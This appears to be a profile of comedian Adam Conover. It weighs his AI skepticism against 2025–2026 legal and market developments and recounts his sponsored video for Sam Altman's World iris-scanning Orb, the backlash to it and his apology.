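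The law on that question is unsettled. Two federal judges in California found in June 2025 that AI companies had made fair use of books, meaning they didn't need the authors' permission, although one judge said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling didn't settle the question for generative AI. Conover's moral complaint doesn't depend on the outcome, since a practice can be legal and still unfair to the people whose work makes it possible. Improvements in the technology have weakened this part of "A.I. is B.S." the least, because if anything they have made the products, and the work that went into them, more valuable.

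### The bubble

"A.I. is B.S." was about hype, but by 2024 Conover was making a financial forecast. He was wrong if he meant that the bubble would burst within months, but falling stock prices in the autumn of 2026 gave some support to a looser reading, that investors were paying too much and would eventually regret it. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

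The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, according to Xinhua (December 2026) in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*. That is still higher than any close in 2024, so investors who sold when Conover warned them would have done worse than those who held through the crash.

There is evidence for both sides in Anthropic's accounts. The company's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Its operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $567 million, or about three cents for every dollar of revenue. That is far from the 2024 picture of a business burning cash with little return. But growth had slowed sharply from the previous quarter, and Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate,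 so the company would be in serious trouble if growth stopped.

But a crash wouldn't show that Conover was right about the technology. Investors can lose a fortune on something useful by paying too much for it too early, as many did with railways and the internet. Conover tended to treat whether AI was a bubble and whether its products were good as a single question, but in 2026 the evidence on the two points in different directions.

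### What he has kept and changed

Conover has not changed his view of superintelligence. The March 2026 episode with Narayanan and Kapoor had "debunking" in its title, and its description presented their essay "AI as Normal Technology" as an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence.

His guests' position leaves more room for change than that title suggests. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called AI transformative and wrote that they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think people and organizations will adapt slowly, which will limit how fast AI's effects appear. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. These views are compatible with rejecting the doomers' forecasts, but much harder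 to reconcile with the claim that AI is glorified autocomplete.

His complaint about the products has changed more. In 2023 he said they barely worked. In June 2025 he released a monologue called "AI Is Making You Dumber", promising "the numbers to prove it". The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because a tool has to do much of people's thinking before it can make them worse at it. The lawsuits he raised with Adler were also about a product that affected its users too strongly, which is a different fault from not working.

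By 2026 he was talking about public opinion of AI. He discussed the "growing cultural rejection of AI" with the journalist Brian Merchant in Factually!'s *Boomers Are Wealth Hoarders, the AI Revolt, and California’s Cursed Governor’s Race*. On June 4 he posted a video called "Welp, everyone HATES A.I." The description of what seems to be the audio version, Factually!'s *Here's Proof EVERYONE hates A.I*, includes the claim that even technology executives are starting to admit this. The descriptions of these episodes don't repeat his forecast that language models would stop improving.

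This claim is easier to defend because it no longer requires Conover to show that AI doesn't work. People may have good reasons to hate a technology that works, especially if it threatens their jobs or uses their writing without payment. But "everyone" is the kind of exaggeration he used to correct, since plenty of people use AI by choice, and the public's dislike of AI doesn't show how capable or dangerous it is.

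## Why did he promote Sam Altman's Orb, and what did it cost him?

In May 2025, about a year before he told his viewers that everyone hates AI, Conover posted a paid advertisement for World, a cryptocurrency and identity project that scans people's eyes with a device called the Orb. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded World. Conover soon deleted the video and apologized later that month in another one, "Why I Became a Crypto Shill".

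### How he makes a living

By then Conover had gone three years without a regular television job. His podcast carries advertising, which its network, Headgum, sells through Gumball, a marketplace for host-read ads. The episode notes also promote his tour and his Patreon page, where fans can pay him directly. He made the World video in the middle of a stand-up tour that lasted a year and a half and ended in April 2026. By the autumn he was on the road again with new material. On his website, he promises to meet the audience after every show and invites offers for live appearances "or any other gigs".

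His 2026 special, "Big Divorce Energy", shows how risky it can be to work without a network. The streaming service Dropout, which grew out of CollegeHumor, had released his previous special, "Unmedicated". He spent tens of thousands of dollars of his own money on the new one and told Fuster that it might earn him nothing. If it did as well as his biggest specials, he said, "maybe I'll get my money back."

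He wasn't sure doing the same with his next hour of material would make sense. A special takes a lot of work, and he thought audiences now wanted something more stripped down. He mentioned the comedian Josh Johnson, who gets huge numbers of views by riffing on the news.

A sponsored video carries much less financial risk, because the sponsor usually agrees to a fee in advance and the work may take only a few days. But it uses up some of his audience's loyalty. When Conover was on truTV, the channel sold the commercials and he didn't have to vouch for the products, as he often does now. In an interview about his podcast, The A.V. Club attributed his loyal following to how deeply he cares about his subjects, and a sponsor who hires him is paying for some of that loyalty.

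### World and the Orb

In 2019, Altman founded Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the project, with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. They originally called the project Worldcoin. It has raised about $250 million from investors. OpenAI's *Worldcoin creating a new identity and financial network*, a page introducing a talk by Blania, describes the project as a "public utility" that gives ownership to everyone and lets people prove they are human and unique.

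The Orb is a shiny sphere about the size of a bowling ball, with cameras inside that photograph a person's irises, the colored rings around the pupils. (News reports often say retinas, which are at the back of the eye.) Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone who has already signed up. If there is no match, the person receives a World ID, a digital credential stored in a phone app. They can then show a website that they are a real person with only one World ID, without giving their name.

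New users also receive some of the project's cryptocurrency, which they need the World app to access. The amount was worth about $50 in 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *Adam Conover apologizes for becoming a "crypto shill"*. The founders also hoped the network could one day distribute a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Preventing people from claiming that payment twice is one reason to check that each person is unique as well as human.

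The main problem that World now promises to solve is bots. AI programs can write convincing posts and run thousands of accounts, so it is getting harder to know whether a person is behind any of them. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, Bateman and Pickles (2026) discussed whether the internet would become unusable or people would have to give up their privacy to prove who they were. Nick Pickles, the guest, had fought bots at Twitter before becoming chief policy officer of Tools for Humanity, so he had an interest in the answer. But the problem is real, and World offers a partial solution, because a person with one World ID can't easily pretend to be a thousand people.

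Critics object that Altman helped create the problem he is offering to solve. Garbage Day's *Sam Altman wants your eyeballs* (2025), an issue of a newsletter about internet culture, called World his version of "they make you sick to sell you the cure." The founders started the project in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so Altman didn't create it in response to ChatGPT. But he was already running OpenAI at the time, and he now stands to gain if its products make the Orb seem necessary.

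The newsletter's more practical objection was that plenty of verified humans already publish AI content. A World ID shows that an account belongs to a person, but not that the person wrote its posts. An episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe with Billy Perrigo, a technology journalist at TIME, raised the question of whether checking people was a way to avoid labeling AI content. World puts the burden on everyone other than AI companies, and labels would shift more of it to those companies.

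The worst evidence against the project concerned how it found its first users. In April 2022, MIT Technology Review published an investigation by Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi, who had interviewed people in several countries where Worldcoin was testing the Orb. They reported that Worldcoin's representatives had used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company acknowledged, and failed to get meaningful informed consent. Many of the people they scanned lived in poor communities, where a small payment or gift was a strong reason to agree. The company also used the scans to train its system. This is more serious than an ordinary misleading sales pitch because people can't replace their irises the way they would a stolen password.

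Governments had also publicly intervened before Conover made his video. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, and in March 2024 Spain ordered it to stop collecting scans. Some of these orders were temporary, and regulators were mostly worried about how World handled biometric data.

### The advertisement

World was launching in the United States that spring and needed publicity there. Conover went to its event on a paid trip, and in May he posted a roughly three-minute video promoting the Orb.

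It was a strange job for him to take, given his earlier work. In October 2023 he interviewed the reporter Zeke Faux about the collapse of cryptocurrency, and Headgum's *Inside the Crypto Crash with Zeke Faux* describes its victims as people who "got caught up in the grift". Three months before the World video, he released a podcast episode called "The AI Hoax is Destroying America". The Orb would have been an excellent subject for "Adam Ruins Everything", because Altman was selling both AI and a way to tell humans from it, and the project's history was much less appealing than its public story.

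Viewers noticed the promotion immediately. Just after the weekend of May 10, the newsletter Garbage Day called it "an embarrassing misfire" for someone who had spent years attacking this kind of thing. Conover had already deleted his post, but the newsletter's writer had expected that and taken a screenshot.

Deleting the advertisement didn't help much. On May 13 Rebecca Watson, the founder of the skeptics' website Skepchick, published "Adam Conover Ruins His Own Reputation". Her video included clips from the advertisement, so people could still see parts of it. Her criticism must have stung more because skeptics had been some of Conover's natural allies. He had headlined the opening night of CSICon, a skeptics' conference, in 2018. On May 14 the website Crypto News ran a headline asking why he was promoting "a cryptocurrency orb". His critics also brought up MIT Technology Review's investigation,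 the kind of source he used to put on screen.

### The apology

"Why I Became a Crypto Shill" was out by May 23. Conover thanked people for yelling at him and said he was "humiliated" by his decision to take World's "easy money". According to The A.V. Club, he spent the first few minutes saying he didn't know why he had done it.

He suggested that he promoted the Orb because he thought he was smarter than World and could quietly make fun of the company while taking its money. The A.V. Club found some support for this in the surviving clips, where he keeps encouraging viewers to make up their own minds, as if anyone who looked clearly at the Orb would be disgusted.

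That may be what he was thinking, but it is a poor defense. A company trying to win over a suspicious public would be glad to have a famous skeptic tell people to decide for themselves. Viewers saw an advertisement whether or not they got the joke. Conover had good reason to expect that some would miss it, because on "Adam Ruins Everything" he had replaced ironic jokes with plain ones to avoid being misunderstood. Even if every viewer had understood, he would have been helping to publicize a product he thought they should avoid.

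Garbage Day had written that World appeared to have "duped" him. His own account is less flattering and more believable. He thought he could outsmart the company, and he liked the money. He didn't say that World had tricked him about what the Orb was.

It is less clear what happened to the money. The A.V. Club reports that he decided not to take it, but the same article also says he regretted taking it. Another account of the apology says he would accept no further money from World, which could mean the company had already paid him something. Both accounts could be true if he had received only part of the fee, or none of it, when he changed his mind. Neither gives an amount or mentions him returning a payment. He evidently gave up at least some of what World had offered, but he had already taken the trip.

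For most of the video he attacked World in the style of his old show. He went through MIT Technology Review's findings about the villagers, and argued that the Orb had no obvious use in people's lives, so the company had to pay people to look into it. He called it "the creepiest tech product Silicon Valley has ever produced". His point about payment is good, but the claim that the Orb is useless goes too far. A website overrun by bots could use it, even if the harm to privacy were too great.

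This was a sensible way to apologize, since people who had heard about the Orb from Conover now heard what he should have told them. It also suited him, because he had always been good at turning his mistakes into material, as in the corrections episode of "Adam Ruins Everything", and criticizing World was easier than explaining how he chooses sponsors. The A.V. Club called the apology "drastic" but wasn't sure it would make up for the damage to his credibility. The article's writer disclosed some minor contact with Conover through the Writers Guild.

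### What it cost him

Conover lost whatever part of the fee he refused, and people who usually agreed with him mocked him for a few weeks. He kept his podcast and continued touring. In September 2025, four months after the video, members of the Writers Guild of America West re-elected him to its board, though they were choosing someone to deal with the studios and may not have cared much about his sponsors.

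He also kept covering AI. For the last "Factually!" episode of 2025, he invited Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, to question his views. Headgum called the episode "An AI Expert Challenges an AI Skeptic", and its description begins by saying that the technology won't disappear even if the bubble bursts.

### His independence and his arguments

No network can cancel the work Conover has done since television, but the World video showed that money could still influence him. The company had an obvious interest in his good opinion and offered to pay for it, and he agreed. He backed out only after his audience objected, so viewers have some reason to wonder about sponsors that nobody complained about. Still, it would be unfair to assume from one bad decision that his opinion is usually for sale, since he admitted this one publicly and made an enemy of the company.

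The fans who pay for Conover's work were furious when he promoted an Altman product, and they were right to be. But relying on them also means he could lose their support by praising an AI product that deserves it. Conover has never said that this affects what he says about AI, but it is a reason to pay attention when he invites someone like Mollick to disagree with him.

Conover's paid deal to promote the Orb for World doesn't make his arguments about AI false, because whether they are right depends on what AI can do and how companies make it. If Altman's money had changed his opinion of AI, it would presumably have made him friendlier to it. He had also made most of those arguments two years before the deal, in "A.I. is B.S."

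The episode matters more for claims that Conover's viewers can't easily check. Much of his appeal is that he and his researchers do the reading for them. MIT Technology Review's investigation had been public for three years when he made the advertisement. Either he hadn't looked into the company properly or he knew its history and went ahead anyway, and both are good reasons to check his sources.

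It also shows a weakness in how he argues. In "A.I. is B.S." he dismissed the fear of superintelligence largely because AI companies had something to gain from it. World could have dismissed his apology the same way, since he badly needed to repair his reputation. But his claims about the villagers didn't depend on his motives, because MIT Technology Review had already reported them.
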